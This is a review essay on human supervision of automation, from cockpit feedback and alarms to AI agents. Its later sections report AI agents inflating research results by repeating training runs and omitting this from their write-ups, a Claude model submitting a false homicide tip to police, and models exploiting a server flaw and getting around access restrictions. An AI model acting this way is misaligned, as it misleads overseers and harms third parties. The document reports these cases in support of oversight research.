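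Touch cues also seem promising for people supervising several vehicles. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people watched for hazards facing autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft. They rated their situation awareness higher with touch cues, alone or combined with visual ones, than with visual cues alone, and their workload didn't increase. These self-ratings are consistent with the flight instructors' results, but they don't show that touch helped anyone find a hazard sooner.

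### Levers that move by themselves

When an automatic system controls a plane's engines, motors usually move the thrust levers to match, so the pilots can see and feel what the system is commanding. The Airbus A320, introduced in the 1980s, left the levers still and showed the thrust on screens instead.

Folkerts and Jorna (1994), in *Pilot performance in automated cockpits*, had eight recently licensed pilots fly with both moving and non-moving thrust levers in a motion simulator. With moving levers, which they preferred, the pilots typically detected problems sooner and were more certain of their thrust estimates. Their greater certainty doesn't show that the estimates were more accurate, and a study of eight newly licensed pilots is limited evidence for choosing a cockpit design.

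Pilots noticed right away when the levers did not move as expected. Folkerts and Jorna suggest that the levers mainly gave prompt feedback on actions the pilots intended, and were less useful for alerting them to surprises. This makes sense if people detect failures by comparing what happens with what they expect. A pilot who has just commanded a climb expects the levers to go forward, but during an uneventful cruise the pilot has no particular expectation about them, just as the crew of Flight 006 had none about the control wheel. Holding the control may help with surprises, since pilots with their hands on the column noticed the ice sooner in van den Eijkel and colleagues' experiment.

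Fixed levers also have advantages. Last and Alder (1991), in *British Airways Airbus A320 Pilots' Autothrust Survey*, concluded from pilots' opinions that the A320's fixed levers were better for engaging autothrust and selecting standard power settings, while moving levers were better for disengaging it and for showing what it was doing. The difference in disengaging matters because the pilot is then taking over control of the engines, and a lever that has followed them is already in about the right position. Last and Alder recommended a compromise in which the levers would move between idle and climb power but keep the notches that make it easy to select a setting.

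### How much is left

A lever shows how much the automation is doing, but a supervisor also needs to know how much more it could do, as with the heater nearing its limit. Drivers may have only seconds to use this information, and the remaining margin is hard to judge by eye.

Suppose a car with adaptive cruise control is catching up with a slower car. If the closing speed is $v$, the gap is $g$, and the slower car holds its speed, the braking needed to avoid a collision is at least

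$$a = \frac{v^2}{2g}$$

At a closing speed of 10 meters per second and a gap of 50 meters, the car needs to brake at 1 meter per second squared, which is half the capacity of a system that can brake at up to 2. If the car hasn't started braking by the time the gap is 25 meters, it needs the system's full capacity. A warning set to go off at that point comes 2.5 seconds after the display would have shown 50 percent. Halving the gap doubles the braking needed, but doubling the closing speed quadruples it, so a driver watching the gap will tend to underestimate how much speed matters.

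In her dissertation, *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback* (2009), Bobbie Seppelt proposed showing this relationship continuously. The driver could see how the traffic was using up the system's capacity, and would learn where its limits were without reaching them. Seppelt and Lee (2019), in *Keeping the driver in the loop*, tested the idea with 48 drivers in a simulator. Some had a continuous display of the cruise control's state relative to its limits, and others had only separate warnings. Those with the continuous display relied on the system more appropriately, understood it better, and more often acted before a failure.

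A second experiment compared a visual display, a sound display, and a combination of the two, and the combination worked best. Drivers can hear a sound while watching the road, but one that people accept during an experiment might annoy them on a long drive. Seppelt and Lee stress that a display's complexity and the sense it uses determine how much attention it takes from driving.

The comparison with warnings doesn't show exactly why the continuous display helped, because the display gave drivers more information and also gave it earlier. An early warning at 50 percent of capacity might provide much of the benefit with less to watch. It would probably teach drivers less about the system, though, because they would see only one point in the approach to the limit.

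This kind of display also depends on the machine measuring its situation correctly. If a sensor fails to detect a stopped car, the system will calculate that no braking is needed and show plenty of capacity in reserve. The display would then reassure the driver just when braking is needed, much as the valve light at Three Mile Island misled the operators who trusted it. Continuous feedback works for limits that the system can measure, such as its braking power, but drivers still need a good mental model and a view of the road for limits that it can't detect.

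### Plans and reasons

Human-factors researchers use "transparency" for the principle that people should be able to see what automation is doing. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) defines it broadly, to include the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities and effects. In a common three-level scheme, the lowest level shows the automation's goal, the next adds its reasoning, and the highest adds the predicted outcome.

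Much of the recent evidence comes from a task in which people choose an uninhabited vehicle, such as a drone, for a mission. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes a program called the Recommender, which offers its best choice as Plan A and another vehicle as Plan B. The advice is sometimes wrong, and the person can accept Plan A or choose Plan B instead. A more transparent display shows how the program weighed each vehicle's abilities.

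In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, more transparency helped on every measure. People got better at telling good advice from bad, decided faster, felt less workload, and trusted the system more. Telling them how confident the automation was didn't improve their accuracy. The experiment didn't measure situation awareness.

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) ran two studies with the same kind of task and found that a more transparent display made people's decisions faster but no more accurate. When they pooled their group's experiments, the gain in accuracy reappeared, along with lower workload and higher trust. If the effect is modest, one failure to find it is unsurprising. The pooled result is better evidence, but it covers one laboratory's work on one task.

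It is less clear why the extra information helps. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that it improved people's decisions only when it came with a recommendation, even though people without recommendations seemed to scrutinize it more. They had predicted that it would be most useful to people without recommendations, as it should be if it simply told people more about the vehicles. Perhaps people find it easier to check a proposed answer against the reasons for it than to work out an answer from the same facts.

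### Trust without understanding

Seeing reasons for advice may also make people more willing to accept it, even if they haven't checked the reasons. Tatasciore and colleagues acknowledge that transparency can increase people's bias toward agreeing with automated advice. Higher trust is therefore an ambiguous result.

An average accuracy score can hide this problem. Suppose the advice is right 80 percent of the time, and consider two displays:

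| | Plain display | Persuasive display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 85% | 95% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 70% | 30% |
| Decisions correct overall | 82% | 82% |

In these invented figures, overall accuracy is the same with both displays. People would probably decide faster with the persuasive display and like it better, but they would catch less than half as many of the automation's mistakes, which makes it much worse for a supervisor whose main job is to catch them. Experimenters can detect this difference only if they report performance separately for right and wrong advice, or measure how well people tell the two apart, as the vehicle experiments have done.

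Rajabiyazdi built a program that advised people on machine maintenance, tested it with 24 participants, and found no evidence that showing the program's rationale improved how people relied on it or how well it worked for them. A rationale helps only people who know enough to see when it is wrong, and maintenance advice may be harder for participants to check than advice about which drone to send.

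### How consistent are the benefits of transparency?

Reviews of transparency have generally been favorable. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites three reviews, including van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir's *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2024), to support the view that transparency can improve accuracy and other outcomes. Bhaskara, who reviewed the evidence for Australia's defense research agency, was more cautious and noted that the highest level of transparency did not always produce the best result.

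These reviews covered few studies. Rajabiyazdi (2023) counts 17 in one and five in another. Both described the results study by study, so she combined ten studies of task performance statistically in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*. She could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. In a talk for TorCHI, a Toronto human-computer interaction group, she said there was little evidence that transparency is a principle that holds across systems. Even in similar settings, different versions of transparency have led to contradictory results.

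This doesn't mean that transparency has no effect. Suppose ten experiments show an average benefit of 0.3 standard deviations, but their results are spread around that average with a standard deviation of 0.6. The uncertainty in the average is then

$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.19$$

and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.73. The true average could be zero or quite large. If most of the spread reflects real differences between displays, and those differences follow a normal curve, about 31 percent of the displays would make performance worse. The average would be of little use to a designer, who is building one particular display.

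The meta-analysis and the Australian results can both be right, because the Australian group gave people similar information for a similar choice each time, while "transparency" in other studies can mean anything from a moving lever to a page of reasons. The evidence favors transparency for checking recommendations in the vehicle task, where it has also tended to reduce workload. It doesn't support a single figure for how much transparency helps supervisors in general, and there is less evidence about its effect on awareness than on performance.

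### An experiment at odds with its own numbers

One recent experiment did measure awareness, and it appears to be strong evidence against transparency. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 US Army aviators on four simultaneous tasks: responding to lights, answering radio calls, keeping a target centered and balancing fuel between tanks. Software estimated their workload from the tasks they were doing. When the estimate was high, the software either took over a task or suggested that the pilot hand it over. In the transparent condition, an extra panel showed the estimate and the thresholds, and let the pilot adjust some settings. In the opaque condition, pilots saw only the switches between manual and automated control.

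Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display increased workload and harmed multitasking and system monitoring, and that the opaque display gave pilots better comprehension and projection. They recommend opaque displays as the default. But most of the averages they report don't match that description. These figures combine the two ways of handing over a task:

| | Opaque | Transparent |
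|---|---|---|
| Workload, as pilots rated it (out of 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| System monitoring score | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Perception | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Comprehension | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Projection | 0.29 | 0.63 |

Pilots rated their workload about the same with both displays, and their multitasking and monitoring scores were higher with the transparent one. Of the three awareness scores, only comprehension was higher with the opaque display. Vogl and colleagues reversed the signs of the performance scores so that higher values meant more workload, which may have caused some of the confusion. But they did not reverse the projection scores, so the reversal can't explain all of it. As it stands, the experiment is poor evidence that transparency raises workload.

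The awareness questions also covered only part of what a supervisor needs to know. One projection question was how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating, which has little to do with predicting what the automation will do.

The way control changed hands had a clearer effect. Pilots who decided whether to hand over a task averaged 0.84 on comprehension, compared with 0.64 when the software decided. One of the comprehension questions asked which tasks had recently been automated, and a pilot who had made that decision would likely know. Asking for the pilot's consent was therefore a form of feedback about the automation's state that the pilot couldn't easily overlook. But it requires a decision each time, and an overloaded pilot may have no attention left to make it.

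### Alarms

An alarm signals that a reading has crossed a threshold. The supervisor then has to work out whether the problem is real, what caused it and what to do, and the alarm may not help with any of this.

*Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes a case in which one small light was not enough feedback. In September 2007, an American Airlines MD-82 was climbing out of St. Louis when a light showed that an engine's starter valve was open. The pilots weren't sure what the light meant and didn't consult the checklist for it. The engine fire alarm went off moments later. This seemed to surprise the first officer, who hadn't expected a stuck valve to lead to a fire. The crew interrupted the fire checklist several times for other tasks and were slow to cut off fuel to the engine. The NTSB found that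 this delay contributed to later failures.

Three years later, the crew of Qantas Flight 32 had the opposite problem. An engine on their Airbus A380 broke apart after takeoff from Singapore, and the debris damaged many other systems. For more than 90 minutes, the crew worked through many alerts about the engines, hydraulics, brakes, fuel and electrical supply. The warning system often displayed instructions to repeat actions they had already taken, while a fuel leak made the plane increasingly unbalanced. The crew eventually set the list of alerts aside and asked what was still working. That gave them a plan they could use, and they landed safely.

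Each alert on Flight 32 may have been accurate by itself. The crew received so many because one event had damaged many systems and the software treated each fault separately. As at Three Mile Island, more alarms would not have helped, because the crew needed an explanation of how the faults were related.

Nuisance alarms do less obvious harm. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and an alarm sounds on 99 percent of flights with the fault and 1 percent of flights without it. In 100,000 flights, there will be 99 real alarms and 999 false ones, so a pilot who hears the alarm has only a 9 percent chance of facing a real fault, even though the alarm seems very accurate. Raising the threshold might cut the false alarms to 100 but also the real ones to 80. Nearly half of the alarms would then be real, but pilots would get no warning of 20 faults. With a single threshold, designers can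 reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, unless they find a better measurement.

### Can designers fix the overload?

A common answer to this dilemma is to grade the alarm, with a faint cue for a possible problem and a stronger one if the danger grows. A false alarm at the first stage then disturbs the supervisor only slightly. In a driving experiment, drivers given graded collision warnings kept a greater safety margin and were less likely to respond inappropriately to nuisance warnings. In a second experiment, people trusted graded warnings more than single-stage ones and found warnings from a vibrating seat less annoying. Grading works well for a danger that builds up, such as a shrinking gap, but an engine that breaks apart leaves no time for a first stage.

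Another answer is to hide most of the information until someone asks for it. In Scerbo and Mouloua's collection, John Deaton and Floyd Glenn describe plans for a display of mechanical faults in Navy helicopters. They interviewed eight crews and found that some pilots wanted as much detail as possible, while others wanted only a general description of the fault. The resulting design starts with a simple warning panel, and the crew can touch the screen for an analysis, other signs to look for and recommended actions. This accommodates both preferences, but many of the buttons flash red when there is new information, so a bad enough failure could still fill the screen with flashing buttons.

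Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when they can choose a more transparent display for each mission. Participants chose it 41 percent of the time, more often for missions that seemed difficult but not for those with more at stake. They were no more accurate than people with a fixed display. A supervisor who is unaware of a problem has no reason to ask for information, so on-demand displays are better suited to explaining problems the supervisor has already noticed than to revealing new ones.

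Designers can also have software filter and rank the alarms. Mosier and colleagues note that the A380's warning system, though highly capable, could not take the whole situation into account and adapt its instructions. A better filter might have shown the Flight 32 crew that most of their alerts had a common cause. But it would have to recognize the situation correctly, and the worst emergencies are often combinations that nobody planned for. If the filter is wrong, it may hide the one alert that doesn't fit. This is a good reason to group related alarms under a heading the crew can open, and to be wary of deleting them. Pilots may also distrust the grouping, at least at first. The helicopter crews told Deaton and Glenn that their main concern was reliability, and that if they weren't confident enough in the new system, they might keep diagnosing faults the old way and use the new system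 only as a backup.

### When feedback helped

The successful displays mostly gave people information they didn't have and couldn't easily infer. The wrist vibrations alerted pilots to changes they would otherwise have missed, and the continuous cruise control display showed a margin that is hard to judge by eye. People also did better when they had time to act on the feedback and something to compare it with, such as a command they had just given or a recommendation they were considering.

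The right remedy also depends on whether people fail to notice a problem or fail to understand it, because a new cue usually helps with only one of these. If pilots already understand nearly every mode change they notice, a wrist vibration that alerts them to changes is worth adding. If they notice changes without understanding them, better training or clearer labels may help more.

How much a display distracts a supervisor depends on what else the supervisor has to do. A continuous display that a driver can hear while watching the road may take little attention, but a panel of reasons may be too much for a pilot who is already doing four tasks. Feedback can also lead people to work on the wrong thing, as harmful performance scores show. A designer therefore has to test a display during a busy period, include both failures that the automation reports correctly and failures that it misses,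 and measure how the supervisor responds to each.

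## What changes when the supervised system is an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes a goal stated in words and carries out a series of actions to reach it, such as editing files or filling in web pages. The displays described so far showed readings that engineers had chosen in advance, whereas someone who supervises an AI agent often gets the agent's own written account of its work.

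When an AI agent is told to "add a refund feature", the goal and the error both depend on how someone reads the instruction, whereas cruise control can calculate its error by subtracting one speed from another. The agent may also take dozens of steps before it replies. If each of 50 steps has an independent 99 percent chance of being right, about 40 percent of runs will contain at least one wrong step. Checking each step for 20 seconds would take a person about 17 minutes per run, which may be longer than doing the task by hand.

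### One task, from instruction to report

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Users can edit the agent's plan before it starts, watch it work and take over the browser. The agent asks for approval before it does anything irreversible. It also records its plan, actions and screenshots in what the researchers call a trace.

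In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits in a year. The family had two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2. Feedback can fail at every stage of such a task:

| Stage | What the person sees | What can go wrong with the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Their own request | Missing: nothing shows that the price depends on whether the family lives in Washington State |
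| Plan | A list of steps | Missing: the plan omits choices that come up only on the website |
| Browsing | A live view and a growing trace | Late: someone busy elsewhere learns of a step after the agent has built on it |
| A price the agent can't find | A line in the trace | Wrong: an estimate can pass for a price from the website |
| Final answer | A sum of money and a summary | Missing: the total doesn't show which price was uncertain |

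Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated the youth price because it couldn't find the real one. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them found the correct answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside the state, one because the agent raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

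A small error in a guess can grow without making the answer look less precise. With invented prices of \$40 for each of the two adults, \$30 for the older child and nothing for the toddler, four visits cost \$440, so passes costing \$300 save \$140. If the older child's ticket is really \$25, the passes save \$120, so a \$5 error in the ticket price makes the estimated saving wrong by \$20.

In another task, the agent had to put a pizza in an online shopping cart. One participant read in the agent's log that the agent had added three items and believed this, but the cart held only two. The log gave the participant incorrect response feedback, and checking the cart would have given them independent state feedback.

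The participants ran three tasks at once, so divided attention probably explains some of what they missed. The researchers wanted to encourage multitasking, and most participants said they would like to leave the agent running while they did something else.

### A faster check that catches no more errors

In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people judge finished answers using three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a text summary linked each statement to a screenshot, and a checklist showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognized 39 percent of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the checklist. They took about six and a half minutes per answer with the flowchart or the linked text and almost nine with the checklist. Each summary came with different tasks, which may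 explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. But a reasonable process is weak evidence that the answer is right, because the agent can still carry out a step badly.

For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full trace and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. The first two rows of this table follow from the percentages and average ratings in the paper:

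| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 s | 221 s |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence after missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 73 to 77 percent, but only because people stopped rejecting correct answers. They didn't catch more errors, and were more confident when they missed one. The study had too few participants to rule out a moderate benefit, and the time saving is also uncertain. Participants could search the web and do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

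The checklist may have caused some of the extra confidence. The researchers prepared it by hand from the agent's trace, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed a green check mark for it. Linking the mark to the trace made the agent's account easier to follow but didn't make it more accurate.

### Defects that pass the tests

Programmers can run the code, which gives them feedback that the agent doesn't have to write. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people use this feedback. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python supervised a coding agent on six small tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment that explained the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, so it passed the checks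 but broke one of the written requirements or failed in an unusual case.

The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Even so, participants found and fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 cases, or 39 percent. When they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 79 percent of the time. The tasks varied in difficulty, with the share of defects resolved ranging from 8 to 75 percent.

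Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. The five-minute difference includes time spent repairing the code as well as checking it.

Visible failures led people to look more closely, but perhaps only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The drop remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but those 11 cases came from just six people. Across the whole experiment, people did about equally well with silent defects whether or not they had already met an obvious one.

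Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They had resolved 28 percent of silent defects before seeing these results, and they resolved 51 percent afterward. Because there was no comparison group that didn't see its results, the improvement may have come from greater care after seeing them or from practice. Participants' confidence hardly changed, and Dissanayake and colleagues found no sign that it had become a better predictor of whether the code was correct.

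It was also hard to tell from the outside who was supervising well. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish good supervisors. People who resolved a silent defect spent 62 percent of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43 percent for those who missed it. An employer who counted clicks and keystrokes as oversight could therefore reward the wrong people. People's own ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, at least for comparing tasks done by the same person. Participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other generally rated themselves more thorough on the one they caught.

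### Reviewing plans and watching live

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who not only checked an agent's finished work but also set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent and monitored it as it ran. Setting limits and planning are attempts to prevent errors, so they don't need feedback on results. They are useful when the agent has misread the request, since a person can see the mistake in the plan before the agent acts. But approving a plan without checking the result is still open-loop. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning did not lead those users to trust the agent appropriately.

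Monitoring an agent live can help people avoid manipulative website designs, such as hidden terms or default settings that favor the company. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people were less likely to fall for these designs in 14 of 16 tasks when they were supervising an agent. But the split screen divided their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions, and they focused so closely on its chosen path that they noticed less of the rest of the page. Someone who avoids a manipulative design without noticing it doesn't learn to recognize it. Participants also reported a heavier mental workload and less sense of control.

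There is less evidence about when an agent should interrupt. Magentic-UI's users liked its clarifying questions and wanted more of them, preferably grouped into a single interruption. But the researchers did not compare agents that asked questions with agents that didn't, so the study can't show how many errors a question prevents or how much time it takes.

### When the agent writes up its own results

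An agent's report of success is useful only if the agent tends to report something different when it fails. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80 percent of its tasks and reports success on all of them, but also reports success on 90 percent of the tasks it fails. A success report then raises the probability that the work is right only from 80 to 82 percent. If the supervisor instead runs an independent test that correct work always passes and faulty work passes 30 percent of the time, a pass raises the probability to 93 percent.

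*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a case in which the agents' reports were misleading. The research group Epoch AI gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU hours each and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model. The target was the improvement human researchers had achieved with a method the models had never seen. After an adjustment for its slower training, Sol achieved 15 percent of that improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

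Both agents nevertheless reported inflated results, because they had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Sol didn't mention the repeats in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. But the agents' own records of their work show that both had recognized the repeats would inflate their scores. In its records, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model).

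The number of runs matters because chance alone can raise the best score. If a useless method's scores follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will be about 3 points above the average. Unless readers know there were ten runs, they can't discount those 3 points or distinguish luck from a real improvement.

Owen and Bye write that the agents' reports "weren't directly untrue", but the reports left out that the methods did little or already existed. A supervisor could therefore check every statement in such a report, find nothing false, and still be misled. Epoch AI's researchers discovered the problem by checking each result and reading the models' records, but this extra work reduces the time the agents save.

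### A false tip to the police

In the second case, nobody noticed an agent's action for more than two months. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions by the company's Claude models during tests and internal work. These actions included using a software flaw to run commands on a server, getting around restrictions to reach data that required payment or an access token, and submitting a sensitive form on a real website.

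According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had instructed its Claude Haiku 4.5 model to make up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" nearby, although the website gave no description.

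| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| September 28 | Anthropic finds it in its test logs | 72 |
| October 7 | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| October 9 | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The date of the discovery comes from Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, labeled as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. In this case, the spam label helped limit the harm, rather than Anthropic's monitoring.

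The logs contained the necessary information from the first day, but no supervisor had received it. The case shows that a complete record doesn't close the supervisor's loop unless something prompts a person to look at the right entry. Three people similarly overlooked the turned control wheel during the fuel leak, but the wheel was in front of them. Nobody may have been watching the automated test that produced these logs, so the case doesn't show how well a person would have noticed the submission at the time. Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

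The gap in the instructions was a separate problem. A person who had to approve every form might have stopped the false tip, but someone who only checked the agent's actions against the list of prohibited ones might have found nothing wrong, because "destructive" could be read to exclude a false tip.

### The same problem, or a new one?

Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, use the same kind of control loop to describe people and machines. They argue that AI makes the problems of older automation worse without changing their structure. If a neural network controls a building's heating, the occupants may find it harder to predict when the heater will turn on, but they could have had the same difficulty with a simpler controller.

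In Schrills and Franke's model, the two loops work well together if three conditions hold. Together, the person and the machine must have adequate information, their goals and methods must not contradict each other on important points, and their outputs must work for the shared task. In the aquarium task, the first condition failed because only the user knew where the family lived. Schrills and Franke also describe loops inside loops. An agent that is writing a sentence may start a web search and decide for itself when it has searched enough, and the user may see none of this.

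They present the model as a framework for organizing research and design, not as a validated theory that predicts behavior. It helps locate a failure, but it doesn't yet show how often supervisors will miss a failure, or whether its three conditions predict anything that existing measures of trust and situation awareness don't.

The studies of agents support much of the argument for continuity. Programmers missed silent defects because the tests passed, much as an operator can miss a leak because the temperature holds steady. People also noticed problems more easily when something drew their attention to those problems.

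The best argument that something has changed is that an agent produces the feedback on its own work. A faulty thermometer can mislead an operator, but its fault usually has a separate cause from the trouble in the plant. When an agent misunderstands a request, the same misunderstanding can affect both its work and its report, so the report is least reliable when the supervisor most needs it. The valve light at Three Mile Island had a similar weakness, but only in one circuit, and engineers could fix it with a sensor. No single sensor can check an agent's reports, because they can cover thousands of different tasks.

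The goal can also change while the agent works. Some Magentic-UI users added items to an order after seeing the menu, or decided that five of the six recipes they had asked for were enough. A driver also has to follow a moving target but can see the road, whereas an agent can't see that its user has changed their mind. The user may not have known what they wanted until they saw a result.

Agents are an improvement in one way, because they produce the kind of running commentary that Norman wanted from automation and can answer questions about it. But Magentic-UI's users found the commentary long and repetitive, and it was sometimes wrong.

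Researchers have tested only some of the older findings on agents. Going by the studies described here, the evidence stands as follows:

| Older finding | Evidence with AI agents |
|---|---|
| People miss faults that leave the output looking normal | Tested, with 36 people checking code |
| A noticeable failure makes people check more closely | Tested, but how long the effect lasts is uncertain |
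| A fuller display can raise confidence without improving detection | Tested, with 12 people |
| People check automation less as it proves reliable | Interviews only |
| Skills fade without use | Interviews only |
| Late feedback leads people to repeat corrections | Assumed |
| More automation makes recovery from a failure worse | Assumed |
| People who have controlled a system are better at watching it | Assumed, with some indirect support |

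In a preliminary study, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another felt that their coding skills were getting rusty. These remarks fit the older research, but they don't show that either person's supervision had become worse.

The indirect support in the last row comes from the main experiment. Beginners in Python resolved 17 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, whereas experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Knowing how to do the work seems to have helped people supervise it. But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and they rated their own skill. The advanced group may also have differed in other ways, so the comparison can't show that writing code by hand made them better supervisors.
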